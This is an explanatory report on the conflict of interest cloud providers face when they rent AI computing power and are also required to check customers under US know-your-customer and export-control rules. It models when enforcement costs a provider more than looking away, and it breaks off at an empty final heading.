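# Conflicts of interest when cloud providers sell computing power and monitor its use

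## What cloud providers sell and why they are asked to watch its use

Cloud providers rent out the computers in their data centres. Many leading AI developers train their systems on these machines, and since 2021 governments and researchers have looked for ways to make providers check who their customers are and how they use the machines. A provider that has to do this earns its revenue from the customers it checks. Thorough checks may lose it a good customer, which gives it a reason to be lax.

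### Renting compute

Cloud customers pay for compute, or computing power, which in AI mostly means time on specialised chips. Providers usually sell it as infrastructure as a service (IaaS), where the customer rents raw processing power, storage and networking and runs its own software on them. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule* (2024) defines IaaS as a service in which the customer controls the operating system, storage and applications, but typically has little control over the underlying hardware. The definition covers both shared machines and machines reserved for one customer, and it includes free trials.

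A cloud provider is like a landlord who lets a workshop. The landlord knows who signed the lease and how much electricity the tenant uses, but would have to go inside to learn what the tenant is making. Firms that sell access to a ready-made AI model are in a different business, and *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) does not cover them.

Three American firms, Amazon Web Services, Microsoft and Google Cloud, held about two-thirds of the world cloud market as of April 2024, according to *Know-Your-Customer Is Coming for the Cloud* (Allison and Triolo, 2024). That market was worth roughly $180 billion, including ordinary servers and storage as well as AI chips. Oracle and IBM also sell cloud services, the Chinese firms Alibaba, Huawei and Baidu compete with the Americans in some countries, and some smaller firms rent out almost exclusively AI chips.

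AI developers depend on these firms because advanced models need data centres with tens of thousands of specialised chips, and few developers can pay for one before they have a product to sell. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) cites an estimate that the compute used in training had grown by a factor of 55 million since 2010, much faster than chips had become cheaper. Some providers also give developers credits for their machines, in effect paying for part of the research.

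Cloud providers and AI developers can have much closer ties than buyer and seller. Heim and colleagues point to OpenAI's partnership with Microsoft and Anthropic's with Amazon and Google. Some firms train models in their own data centres, so the provider and the AI developer are the same company. Heim and colleagues want oversight to cover these firms too, since an AI developer could otherwise escape it by calling its usage internal.

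### Dual role and conflict of interest

A firm has a dual role when it profits from selling a service and is also responsible for monitoring how customers use it. This creates a conflict of interest, meaning that the firm's financial interest could distort a judgement that others trust it to make, whether or not it actually does.

In a hypothetical case, a compliance analyst at a cloud provider notices that a large customer's payments come from a company that is not listed in its ownership records. She can ask for an explanation, restrict the account or close it. The conflict of interest exists as soon as she receives the case, even if she closes the account that day, because her employer earns more if she accepts a weak explanation. Leaving the account open does not by itself show misconduct, since the explanation may be true. To prove misconduct, an investigator would need evidence that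 she or her managers knew the explanation was false or deliberately avoided finding out.

Pointing out a conflict of interest is not an accusation of wrongdoing. But a clean record doesn't resolve the conflict, because a provider that never checks for violations will report none, just as a provider whose customers are all honest will.

A conflict of interest can also make a provider too strict. Google, for example, trains AI models and rents chips to Anthropic, a competitor. A provider in that position might gain from treating a customer harshly, or from learning more about the customer's work than the monitoring requires. Most of the worry in this field is about leniency, but a good arrangement has to guard against excessive strictness too.

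Governments have given private firms this kind of task before. Lawyers call a firm a gatekeeper if it can prevent a customer's wrongdoing by refusing its service. Heim and colleagues mention airlines, which must verify passengers' identities and turn some away, and banks, which must keep records and help stop illicit flows of money. Cloud providers already have legal duties to detect and report child sexual abuse material.

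The airline comparison is weaker than it looks because an airline that turns away one passenger loses one fare, while the customers Heim and colleagues have in mind run jobs that cost tens to hundreds of millions of dollars or more.

### The four jobs

Governments that want to know who is training powerful AI models rely largely on what developers report about themselves, and Heim and colleagues warn that developers have growing incentives to obscure the results. Cloud providers can give governments a second source of information, because they bill customers for compute and so know roughly how much each one uses.

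A cloud provider can also cut off access to a rented chip at any time, which a seller of chips cannot do. Egan and Heim observe that once a chip has left the country, the exporting government can neither take it back nor control its use.

Heim and colleagues divide the work into four jobs.

| Job | What the provider does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Securing systems | Helps protect the developer's models, trade secrets and data against theft and attack | Stops thieves from copying a model's weights, the numbers that the model learned in training |
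| Keeping records | Stores high-level information about who used how much compute | Keeps usage records that let officials look into a suspected failure to report a large training run |
| Verifying activities | Checks customers' identities, particular activities and broad properties of their AI systems | Confirms that a developer has reported a training run above the legal threshold |
| Enforcing rules | Limits or cuts off compute for customers who break the rules | Refuses to run a model that lacks a required licence |

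Reporting to the authorities is a further task, which Heim and colleagues treat separately from these four.

The conflict of interest is stronger in some of these jobs than in others. Customers want security and will pay for it, so the provider's interest in security mostly matches the public's. Records cost something to keep, but providers already hold much of the information for billing, and a record doesn't hurt sales until somebody acts on it. Verification is more awkward because a provider that checks may find something it would rather not know. Enforcement means losing the customer. Heim and colleagues are more cautious about enforcement and propose it only for some cases.

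The scheme covers only the small group of customers who build frontier AI, meaning the most capable models. This narrow scope is meant to spare everyone else the burden, which is sensible. But it also means that the customers the provider must watch most closely are the ones it has the most reason not to offend.

Heim and colleagues think the jobs are technically feasible, in part through workload classification, the practice of inferring what kind of computation a customer is running from usage metadata such as chips rented, hours and power. The incentives are a harder problem. If developers' reports about themselves are unreliable because developers have something to gain, a report from a provider that depends on developers' payments deserves some suspicion too. Heim and colleagues accept that governments would also have to regulate the providers.

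### How the idea arose

The first American attempt was a response to hacking. In 2020 the public learned of the SolarWinds breach, in which hackers linked to Russia entered US government networks, in part by hijacking cloud services that Microsoft managed. On 19 January 2021, at the end of his first term, President Trump signed an order on the use of American IaaS by "foreign malicious cyber actors". It directed the Commerce Department to propose rules requiring US cloud providers to verify the identity of their foreign customers. The department asked for public comments that September, according to its Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS). The effort then stalled, which Allison and Triolo attribute partly to industry resistance.

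Export controls revived calls for cloud providers to monitor how customers use their computing power. In October 2022 the United States barred the chip designer Nvidia from selling its most advanced AI chips directly to Chinese companies, but those companies could still rent them. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) reports that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had advised that selling computing capacity fell outside the export rules, since the provider ships nothing to the user. The November 2026 export rule it describes has since narrowed this gap.

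In 2023 Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, endorsed know-your-customer (KYC) checks for AI. The practice comes from banking, where it means verifying who a customer is, who owns it and what it wants the service for. One plausible reason for a seller of compute to ask for such a rule is that a common standard keeps strict providers from losing business to lax ones, because a customer refused by one provider cannot simply go to the next.

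Egan and Heim developed the idea the same year. They proposed that the US government set a threshold in total computing operations and revise it regularly as training methods improve. Providers can calculate operations from the chip-hours they already bill. Above the threshold, providers would gather information on customers, look for fraud, keep records and report anyone who fitted the government's "high-risk" profile. The government could then order a provider to deny access to particular customers.

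They argued against a complete ban on Chinese use of American clouds because they thought US firms would lose market share while China built up its own capacity or found access elsewhere. They also wanted the government to design the scheme with the industry. Officials would need the providers' technical knowledge, but the firms that stood to lose business under the rules would help write them.

On 30 October 2023 President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, a broad order on AI. It called for identity checks on foreign cloud customers and for reports to the government when such customers trained highly capable models. The Commerce Department published its proposed rule on 29 January 2024. Gina Raimondo, then Commerce Secretary, explained in an interview quoted in ITPro's *US proposes new ‘know-your-customer’ restrictions on cloud providers* that there was little point in denying China chips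 if Chinese developers could train their models in American data centres.

The U.S. Department of Commerce's draft rule required each US provider to run a written customer identification programme. Before opening an account for a foreign customer, the provider had to collect the customer's name, address, means of payment, email address, telephone number and internet addresses. It also had to identify the beneficial owners, the people who exercise substantial control over the customer or hold at least 25 per cent of it. The provider had to keep these records for at least two years after the account closed and make sure that foreign resellers of its services did the same. If the customer and all its owners turned out to be American, the rule required nothing more. Egan and Heim had wanted a scheme that could also support domestic safety rules.

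The draft specified which facts providers had to collect but gave them much more latitude over what to do with a doubtful customer. Each provider would write its own procedures for when it could not form a "reasonable belief" about who the customer was, including when to refuse an account, when to let the customer continue under closer watch and when to close the account. Although the draft provided for compliance assessments and the government could order a provider to shut out particular foreign customers, the provider would still make the everyday decisions, which are the ones a conflict of interest affects.

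The reports on AI training had another weakness. They were to include the expected amount of compute, the start and end dates, and information about the model and the customer's cybersecurity. Allison and Triolo expected that providers would have to ask customers for the more sensitive information, such as their safety testing and past security breaches. The provider would then only be repeating what the developer told it, so its report would not be independent evidence on those points.

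Comments closed on 29 April 2024, and Allison and Triolo reported that officials hoped to issue a final rule by the end of the year, but they did not. *Who killed Trump's AI order?* in Gulf News reports that Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, on his first day back in office. That order was the basis for the training reports, while the identity checks go back to an order Trump himself issued in 2021. AGORA, a database of AI laws and policies, lists the rule as proposed and not yet enacted, which means it isn't binding. However, AGORA's entry is based on a text collected in March 2025, and the status may have changed since then. Readers who need the current status can look it up under the rule's regulation number, 0694-AJ35 (U.S. Department of Commerce, 2024).

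### Questions for judging an arrangement

Someone who has to design or judge a dual-role arrangement can take the questions in this order:

1. Which monitoring duties do the law and the provider's contracts already impose?
2. What would the provider lose by enforcing the rules against a customer, and what does it risk by looking away?
3. How have banks and internet providers behaved when they had similar duties and similar reasons to neglect them?
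4. What can the provider see of a customer's activity, and what can a customer hide?
5. How have cloud providers treated large customers who came under suspicion?
6. Who inside the firm decides on a suspicious account, and can sales staff influence that decision?
7. Who outside the firm tests whether the monitoring works?
8. Should the firm that sells the compute do the monitoring at all?

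## Identify the provider's legal duties to monitor

A cloud provider's monitoring duties come from several laws and from its own contracts. One way to sort them is to ask who could act against a provider that had never checked anything about its customers. If a regulator could penalise the provider immediately, it has a duty to check. If an official would first have to prove that someone at the provider knew of the misuse, the provider only has a duty to act on what it knows. If nobody outside the firm could do much, the supposed duty is a promise in the provider's terms of service.

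### Three kinds of duty

Compulsory customer checks are the clearest duty to monitor. The provider must carry them out for every customer of a certain type, suspicious or not, and a regulator can test compliance by asking for the files. The identity checks that the U.S. Department of Commerce (2024) proposed would be a duty of this kind if they became binding. In January 2026, BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) made customer checks against unauthorised remote access a condition of certain chip export licences, so the agency can enforce them through the licence.

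US law forbids companies to deal with people and firms on the government's sanctions lists. Although this is a ban, it works like a duty to screen customers, because the Treasury Department can fine a company that served a listed customer without knowing it.

American law requires a provider that learns of child sexual abuse material on its machines to report it to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, which passes reports on to the police. The government can seek fines from a provider that knowingly fails to report. But the law doesn't require providers to search for the material, so a provider that doesn't know of any has no duty to report.

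Promises in the terms of service are the weakest kind of legal duty to monitor. Most providers publish an acceptable-use policy that lists what customers may not do with the machines, such as attacking other networks. The policy binds the customer, but it typically allows the provider to suspend the account without requiring it to act. A third party harmed by the misuse usually has no contract with the provider and can't enforce the policy. A consumer-protection agency might step in if a provider advertised monitoring that it never carried out, since that could amount to deception.

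A provider with a conflict of interest has the most room to act on it where the law lets it choose not to monitor. Before reading an arrangement in detail, it helps to sort its clauses by whether they require the provider to monitor, because a long list of duties may contain very few that a regulator can enforce against a provider that doesn't know how its customers use its computing power.

### The rule on remote access

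The newest American duty depends on what companies know, but BIS also put strong pressure on them to find out. According to BIS's *Advancing national security through technology leadership and vigilant export controls*, the agency published the rule, "Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors", on 19 November 2026. It took effect that day as 15 CFR 744.24, part of the export regulations (RIN 0694-AK50). It is an interim final rule, so it binds companies while BIS takes comments, which are due by 19 January 2027. BIS (2026) said the rule is meant to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get around the limits on chip exports.

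The rule applies to anyone who exports or re-exports advanced AI chips, or transfers them within a foreign country. They need a licence if they know the chips are going to a data centre that gives, or will give, companies from restricted countries access to more than 12 million "aggregate TPP". Total processing performance (TPP) is the American measure of a chip's computing power, and aggregate TPP is the sum over a group of chips. The restricted countries are Macau and the countries under US arms embargoes. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) lists 24 embargoed countries, including China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. A company counts as coming from a restricted country if it or its ultimate parent company has its headquarters there. BIS decides on licence applications case by case.

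#### The threshold in chips

A chip's TPP is its peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. Nvidia's H100 performs roughly 990 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is about 15,800. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) puts it at 15,832. Dividing the threshold of 12,000,000 by 15,832 gives 757.96, so a data centre exceeds the threshold when it rents out its 758th H100 to restricted companies. TechCrunch's estimate is about 750, as cited in The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026).

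Newer chips are faster, so it takes fewer of them. National Law Review worked out these figures:

| Hardware | Approximate TPP per unit | Units needed to exceed the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 or H200 | 15,832 | 758 |
| AMD MI325X | 20,919 | 574 |
| Nvidia B200 | 36,000 | 334 |
| Nvidia B300 | 54,000 | 223 |
| Nvidia GB300 rack (72 B300 chips) | 3,888,000 | 4 |

Four racks hold far fewer chips than the tens of thousands that a leading developer needs for training. The threshold is also less than half of what each customer could have received in a year without a licence under the January 2025 AI Diffusion Rule, which BIS never enforced and has now withdrawn. Because the threshold is so low, the new rule will affect providers' dealings with mid-sized customers as well as the largest ones, and mid-sized customers are easier to turn away.

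TPP measures speed, so the threshold does not depend on how long a customer rents the chips. A Chinese company that rents 800 H100s for a week exceeds it, while one that rents 700 for a year does not, even though the second company does about 45 times as much computing. Egan and Heim's proposal, which set its threshold in total operations, would have ranked the second company higher.

A provider has to add up a customer's access across "linked data centers", meaning sites whose networks let them share resources, balance workloads and copy data as a single system, so it can't stay under the threshold by spreading the customer's computing over several such sites. It is less clear how a provider should treat separate customers, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026). If two unrelated Chinese firms each rent 400 H100s from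 the same provider, each has access to about 6.3 million TPP, but together they have about 12.7 million. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) suggests that operators consider keeping the machines that serve restricted customers separate from the rest, and that the industry's comments to BIS raise the question of how to add up access.

#### Parents and customers' customers

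A company in Singapore with a Chinese ultimate parent counts as Chinese. BIS expects customer checks to go further and cover any direct or indirect ownership or control by people or companies in restricted countries. BIS's reason, quoted in National Law Review, is to stop companies from escaping "through corporate restructurings or spinoffs".

A provider may also have to ask its customers who their customers are, because in the rule's preamble BIS includes customers from unrestricted countries that train AI models for a restricted company, take part in such training or merely provide the company with models. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer warns that existing contracts may not give the provider a right to this information.

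The rule makes an exception for computing that serves only a "commercial recommender system", such as the software that ranks products in an online shop. The supplier must report the arrangement to BIS. Katten advises companies to confirm that they can use the exception before relying on it, because BIS's explanation gives operators of such systems 90 days and then appears to require a licence.

#### Chips already in place

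Chips can fall under the rule without moving. Suppose a provider in Norway lawfully bought 5,000 H100s in 2025 and has rented them to European firms. If it now rents 1,000 of them to a Chinese company, BIS treats the change of use as a transfer within Norway, and the provider needs a licence even if it had no part in exporting the chips. WilmerHale notes that foreign data centres run by American companies get no exemption. This is the most important clause in the rule for providers, because it means that accepting a large customer, an ordinary commercial decision, can require the government's permission.

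Providers that were already supplying restricted companies with a "significant" volume of computing power have a 90-day transition period, which ends on 17 February 2027. BIS didn't define "significant" for this purpose, though it seems to have had the 12 million threshold in mind. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer stresses that providers must have the licence by that date and that an application isn't enough. Those that keep supplying without one "face future export restrictions". A provider that is unsure about a valuable customer has to decide within weeks whether to apply, which would draw BIS's attention to the account.

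Data centres inside the United States are a large gap. National Law Review points out that section 744.24 doesn't apply to them because their chips haven't been exported. A Chinese developer could rent 5,000 chips in Virginia without triggering it, although other laws might still restrict the rental. The 2024 proposal on identity checks would have covered that rental.

### When a provider counts as knowing

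Under the licence requirement, a firm is liable only if it knew of the misuse or was aware of a high probability of it. The export regulations also let officials infer that awareness from a firm's wilful avoidance of the facts. This rule is more useful against a manager who tells an analyst to stop asking questions than against a firm that never hired an analyst.

Imagine two providers abroad, one careful and one incurious. Each rents 1,000 H100s to a Singapore company that secretly belongs to a Chinese group. The careful provider orders an ownership report and discovers the parent. It now has knowledge, so it must get a licence or reduce the customer's access. The incurious provider accepts only the company's registration certificate. To penalise it, officials would have to show that its staff were aware of a high probability of Chinese ownership or deliberately avoided learning of it, and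 the lack of a report may not prove either. If the careful provider had delayed acting on its report, its own compliance file would have been the best evidence against it. It also loses revenue that the incurious provider keeps, and this difference grows with the size of the account.

To try to deal with this, BIS expects a supplier of chips or servers to obtain and keep records of the data centre's customer checks, including checks on who owns or controls the customers, according to another National Law Review (2026) article. The supplier must be able to show these records to the agency. If the data centre can't or won't provide enough information, the supplier has a "red flag", the export-control term for a warning sign. The supplier is then presumed to know about the forbidden use and may not go ahead without a licence unless it first resolves the matter.

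This means a supplier can no longer excuse itself by saying, even truthfully, that it knows nothing about a data centre's customers. If the data centre refuses to answer questions about them, that refusal now counts against the supplier. A provider that never checked ownership will have a problem when it next orders chips, because it will have to produce those checks.

A provider that already owns all the chips it needs is under less pressure, because no supplier has a pending sale to hold back. The presumption also fits poorly when the provider itself makes the transfer by renting installed chips to a new customer. The wording, as National Law Review quotes it, covers a foreign data centre that withholds information from somebody else, and in a rental it isn't obvious who has withheld information from whom. Officials may then have to prove awareness or wilful avoidance again.

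The records can also be poor. A supplier needs "sufficient information", but one that wants the sale may treat sparse records as sufficient. If the customer forged its ownership chart, the provider can keep the chart on file and pass it to the supplier without either company knowing it is false.

A regulator could close some of these gaps by dropping the knowledge requirement, as sanctions law does for civil fines, but that would punish providers that a skilled fraudster had deceived. A fairer rule would require providers to check who owns each large customer. A provider that couldn't show it had done so would be in breach whoever the customer turned out to be, and a provider that had checked properly would have a defence if the customer had lied.

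### Doubts about the agency's authority

It is uncertain whether BIS had the power to issue all of this. BIS issued its earlier advice on rented computing in January 2009, according to Legal 500's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule On Remote Access To Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), and confirmed it in 2014.

A bill before Congress, the Remote Access Security Act, would expressly allow the government to restrict foreign adversaries' remote access to AI chips through cloud services. WilmerHale observes that BIS had argued for the bill, apparently because it thought it needed a change in the law, but then issued the rule without one. The House of Representatives has passed the bill, but in mid-November 2026, Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia warns customers of new US rule* reported that it had been stuck in the Senate for more than ten months, with about 31 days left before adjournment. If the bill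 does not pass both chambers before this Congress ends, its supporters will have to start again in the next one.

The best defence of BIS is that the rule controls chips, and export officials have long set conditions on what foreign buyers may do with American goods. The agency calls the new control "a logical extension of existing controls", according to a TechCrunch passage reproduced by The Vanguard USA. This defence is convincing for a new shipment to a data centre with Chinese customers. It is less convincing for the chips in Norway, which stay in the same racks with the same owner while only the customer changes.

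BIS also claims that some earlier rentals were already unlawful. It cites section 744.23, a 2023 control that requires a licence to export advanced chips for a restricted company. BIS reads this as covering chips for a data centre where such a company is the main remote user, with more than 50 per cent of the computing power. It wants companies that broke this requirement to report themselves. According to *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend To D:5 And Macau-Headquartered Entities* (Wise, 2026), the agency had issued guidance on the 2023 requirement on 31 May 2026.

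Several lawyers doubt BIS's claim. National Law Review objects that the 2023 text didn't expressly mention rented computing, and Morrison Foerster calls the agency's assertions about past deployments contestable. Contrary to BIS, Legal 500 describes such rentals as lawful until the new rule.

The old test and the new threshold cover different providers. A data centre that rents 600 of its 1,000 H100s to a Chinese firm meets the old 50 per cent test, but the rented chips fall below the new threshold of 12 million TPP. A data centre that rents 20,000 of its 100,000 H100s to the same firm does not meet the old test, although the firm has access to 26 times the new threshold.

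The agency's claim about the past makes it risky for a provider to review its old contracts. The review might reveal violations that BIS would never have heard of, and if a court later rejects the agency's reading, a provider that reported itself will have confessed to something lawful. Katten recommends talking to a lawyer before disclosing anything. Even an honest provider has some reason to put off the review until the dispute is over.

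### Sellers who monitor one another

Under the rule, the chipmaker or server maker has to ask about the cloud provider's customers, and the provider may have to ask about its customers' customers. Katten recommends that contracts ban use and resale by restricted companies and include rights to audit, suspend and terminate. It also advises lenders to examine export compliance before they finance a data centre. Terms like these can help enforce a provider's promises, because a supplier or bank can act when the provider breaks them.

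Each seller in the chain monitors a company that pays it, so the seller above the provider has the same conflict of interest as the provider. A chain still has advantages over a single monitor. Several companies hold records of the same chips, which makes a false record easier to catch. A chipmaker with more buyers than chips can also refuse one buyer and sell to another, so it may lose less money by being strict than the provider would.

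BIS receives information about shipments of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil even when no one is suspicious. These shipments now need a licence whatever their use, unless the recipient or its ultimate parent has its headquarters in the United States. Suppliers must report exempt shipments to BIS each month, listing the parties, product, quantity and total processing performance (TPP). The reports show who received the chips, but not who later rents them.

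Nvidia, which designs most of the chips in question, has begun to monitor its cloud customers. *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) reports Nvidia's announcement on 30 November 2026 that neoclouds (cloud providers that specialise in AI chips) outside the United States must use its free Fleet Intelligence tool. Nvidia also said that it would apply the remote-access rule to its servers worldwide. Earlier, Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* relayed a Bloomberg report that providers in Southeast Asia had to enrol to become official Nvidia partners. Partners get Nvidia's public endorsement and preferred access to its chips, which Nvidia can withhold from providers that do not enrol.

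The provider installs Fleet Intelligence on its own machines. The software collects data on the chips' condition and estimates their location, partly from how long messages take to travel over the network. A signal in optical fibre covers about 200 kilometres in a millisecond, so if a message and its reply take 10 milliseconds in total, the chip is within about 1,000 kilometres of the machine at the other end. The system covers more than 100,000 chips, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026). Operators can also use it to verify their chips' identity and location for BIS audits, according to eTeknix's *NVIDIA Requires Cloud AI Providers to Reveal GPU Locations*. When Tom's Hardware described the earlier partner requirement, Nvidia did not automatically receive location data from every user.

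Location data can expose smuggling, since a smuggled chip turns up in the wrong place or stops reporting. It is much less useful for enforcing the rule on remote access, because a chip that a Chinese company rents in Malaysia is at its declared location. Nvidia still depends on the provider's customer checks to learn who is using the chip.

Tom's Hardware reports that Nvidia has also set up an oversight committee for national security policy, export compliance and trade risk, which will work with outside experts. In its November announcement, Nvidia added a team for national security and global intelligence. Faisal (2026) notes in *Nvidia Makes Foreign Neoclouds Track GPUs With Fleet Intelligence* that the announcement came a day before the chief executive, Jensen Huang, was due to face questions in Congress. Such political pressure may do more than the rule itself to make a seller strict,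 but it can fade.

The evidence for a limit on Chinese business is weaker. Tom's Hardware reports that Nvidia has started requiring partners to sell 51 per cent of their services to non-Chinese clients. Radar Digital's *Nvidia limits data center business with China to 49%* (2026) describes this as verbal guidance from Nvidia for new contracts, and leaves open whether it is mandatory. The figure fits the 50 per cent test in the older control, but meeting it doesn't ensure compliance with the new rule. If the limit applies to chips, a provider with 10,000 H100s could satisfy Nvidia while renting 4,900 of them to a Chinese company, which is more than six times the threshold.

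## Calculate what enforcement would cost the provider

The law often lets a cloud provider decide what to do about a suspicious customer. Anyone who knows a few facts about the account can estimate how strong the provider's financial incentive is not to enforce its rules. A regulator can make this estimate as easily as the provider's managers can, and use it to identify the accounts that most need outside attention.

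### A simple model

Suppose a provider has good evidence that a customer is breaking the rules and must either close the account or look away. If it closes the account, it loses the profit it would otherwise have earned:

*cost of enforcing = yearly revenue × profit margin × expected remaining years*

Looking away costs nothing unless somebody exposes the misuse, so its expected cost is:

*cost of looking away = probability of exposure × loss if exposed*

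The loss includes fines, legal costs and business from other customers who leave.

In this invented example, a customer pays $400 million a year, the provider keeps 35 per cent as profit, and the customer would have stayed for three more years. Closing the account costs the provider 400 × 0.35 × 3 = $420 million. If the provider ignores the violation instead, and there is a 5 per cent chance that this is exposed at a cost of $3 billion, the expected cost is 0.05 × 3,000 = $150 million. A provider that cared only about money would ignore the violation, because it would be $270 million better off on average than if it closed the account.

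The two costs are equal when the probability of exposure is 420 ÷ 3,000, or 14 per cent. An outsider such as a regulator rarely knows the true probability, but can calculate this break-even point and ask whether the provider might reasonably think its chance of getting caught is lower.

For a customer that pays $1 million a year, with everything else the same, closing the account costs $1.05 million, and the break-even probability falls to 0.035 per cent, or about one in 2,900. Even if this customer's misuse would cost the provider only $30 million, the break-even probability would be 3.5 per cent. That is below the assumed 5 per cent, so closing the account would still save the provider money.

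So the model predicts that the provider will be lenient with its largest customers, because the profit at stake grows in proportion to what a customer pays, while the loss from exposure usually grows more slowly. The prediction weakens if scandals involving big customers are much more expensive for the provider or much more likely to come out. This is plausible, since journalists are more interested in a famous AI developer than in an unknown start-up.

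The provider's managers also estimate the probability of exposure themselves. An estimate of 5 per cent justifies keeping the $400 million customer, while an estimate of 15 per cent justifies dropping it. Nobody could prove either one wrong, so a conflict of interest can influence the estimate without anyone lying.

Managers can also restrict an account without closing it. If the provider switches off only the services involved in the misuse, and these make up a tenth of the account, it loses $42 million and the break-even drops to 1.4 per cent. Providers will therefore probably restrict large customers' accounts and close small customers' accounts.

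### Larger fines and likelier detection

A government can raise the loss, the probability of exposure, or both. The table applies some changes to the invented $400 million customer.

| Probability of exposure | Loss if exposed | Expected cost of looking away | Cost of enforcing | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | $3 billion | $150 million | $420 million | Look away |
| 5% | $6 billion | $300 million | $420 million | Look away |
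| 10% | $3 billion | $300 million | $420 million | Look away |
| 10% | $6 billion | $600 million | $420 million | Enforce |
| 15% | $3 billion | $450 million | $420 million | Enforce |
| 5% | $8.4 billion | $420 million | $420 million | Neither |

In practice, raising the chance of exposure works better than raising the loss, even though doubling either would in theory double the expected cost. This is because a company can't lose more than it is worth. A small provider worth $2 billion, with a 5 per cent chance of exposure, faces an expected cost of at most $100 million, however large the fine. Regulators may also hesitate to bankrupt a company whose machines hospitals and banks rely on.

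Fines that grow with the size of the account would remove the advantage that large customers enjoy. Under US export law, the maximum civil penalty is already a fixed sum per violation or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater. If officials counted three years' rent as the transaction, the $400 million customer would expose the provider to a fine of $2.4 billion, and the break-even would be 17.5 per cent. For the $1 million customer, the fine would be $6 million and the break-even would be the same. The provider would still ignore violations by both customers unless it expected a better than 17.5 per cent chance of getting caught.

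The invented $3 billion is a large figure. According to Microsoft's *Form 10-K* (2026), its annual report to the US securities regulator, the company had set aside $553 million for all its legal liabilities as of June 2026. It considered further losses of about $400 million reasonably possible. These sums exclude tax disputes and any business the company might lose in a scandal.

A fine can deter a division less when the company shares the cost among all its divisions. Microsoft spreads certain corporate costs, including legal settlements and fines, across its three divisions, generally in proportion to their gross margin or headcount. Gross margin is revenue minus the direct cost of providing the service. Intelligent Cloud, the division that includes Azure, produced about 35 per cent of the company's gross margin. If Microsoft divided a $3 billion loss by gross margin, Intelligent Cloud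 would bear roughly $1.06 billion while keeping all the profit from the customer. Its break-even would be about 40 per cent instead of 14. Microsoft says its allocations vary with the facts, so it might charge a very large fine to the division responsible, and a board can decide in advance to do so.

### The extra liability from having looked

Before a provider has evidence of misuse, it must decide whether to look for any. Looking can increase its liability where the law punishes only those who knew about the misuse.

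Suppose, again with invented numbers, that there is a 10 per cent chance that the $400 million customer is breaking the rules. If the provider never checks, exposure would cost it only $1 billion, because officials couldn't prove that it knew. If it checks, finds the misuse and keeps the customer, exposure would cost $3 billion. The chance of exposure is 5 per cent in both cases.

| Policy | Calculation | Expected cost |
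|---|---|---|
| Never check | 10% × 5% × $1 billion | $5 million |
| Check, but keep the customer regardless | 10% × 5% × $3 billion | $15 million |
| Check, and close the account if the customer is breaking the rules | 10% × $420 million | $42 million |

Never checking is the cheapest policy even before the provider pays for the checks. The honest policy costs $37 million more.

A fine for failing to check can close this gap, and it can be much smaller than the fines in the previous table. If an inspector has a 25 per cent chance of asking for the customer's file, a $150 million fine for not having one adds $37.5 million to the expected cost of never checking. The inspector only has to prove that the file is missing, not that misuse occurred.

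But the provider could avoid this fine by checking and then keeping the customer anyway, at a cost of $15 million. That stops being worthwhile only if the finding makes exposure more likely. If an outside auditor reads the files and this raises the chance of exposure to 15 per cent, keeping a customer the provider knows is breaking the rules costs $45 million, slightly more than the honest policy. A duty to check therefore requires someone outside the firm to read the results.

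### Renting the chips to somebody else

The 35 per cent margin is probably too low for a large provider. Microsoft's Intelligent Cloud division made an operating profit of $57.0 billion on revenue of $137.8 billion in the year to June 2026, a margin of 41 per cent. Microsoft's *Earnings Release FY26 Q4* gives a gross margin of 66 per cent for its whole cloud business, which includes office software. At 66 per cent, the invented customer would be worth $792 million over three years and the break-even would be 26 per cent.

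Neither margin measures exactly what a provider loses when a customer leaves, though. The provider has already paid for the chips and the building, so an empty data centre saves it little besides electricity. While the chips are idle, it loses nearly all of the revenue. If they stayed idle for three years, it would lose up to $1.2 billion, and the break-even would be as high as 40 per cent. If it found a new tenant at the same price after three months, it would lose about $100 million, and the break-even would be 3.3 per cent. In that case, a 5 per cent chance of exposure would make enforcement the cheaper choice.

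The market for chips therefore matters as much as the fine, and in August 2026 it was tight. Fortune (2026) reported that the chief executive of CoreWeave, a neocloud, said capacity was sold out. The company's backlog of signed but unbilled deals had grown by 246 per cent in a year to $104.2 billion.

*Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025), a staff report from the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), gives evidence on the same point from inside the largest providers. In January 2024 the FTC, which enforces competition law, ordered Microsoft, Amazon, Google's parent company Alphabet and the AI developers OpenAI and Anthropic to hand over documents about their partnerships. The report draws on those documents, which run to September 2024. In one, a provider complains that a few large customers with steep discounts were using a disproportionate share of its scarce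 chips. Such a provider might even earn more by replacing a large customer with smaller ones at full price.

The provider would be taking a risk, however. The FTC also quotes a 2023 document in which a provider regretted turning away start-ups that needed chips for short periods but couldn't commit to long contracts. A large customer's long commitment is valuable even at a discounted price, especially to a provider that has to pay for a data centre whether or not it is full.

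Providers have taken on many such costs. As of June 2026, Microsoft had signed $329.1 billion of leases that had not yet begun, mostly for data centres, with terms of up to 20 years. Its contracts with business customers had an average duration of only about 2.3 years. If demand for AI fell, a provider with long leases and short contracts would struggle to replace a customer it had dropped. Regulators should expect providers to be more tempted to be lenient in a slump, and a provider's good record from years when computing power was scarce would be a poor guide to its behaviour then.

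### Dependence on a few customers

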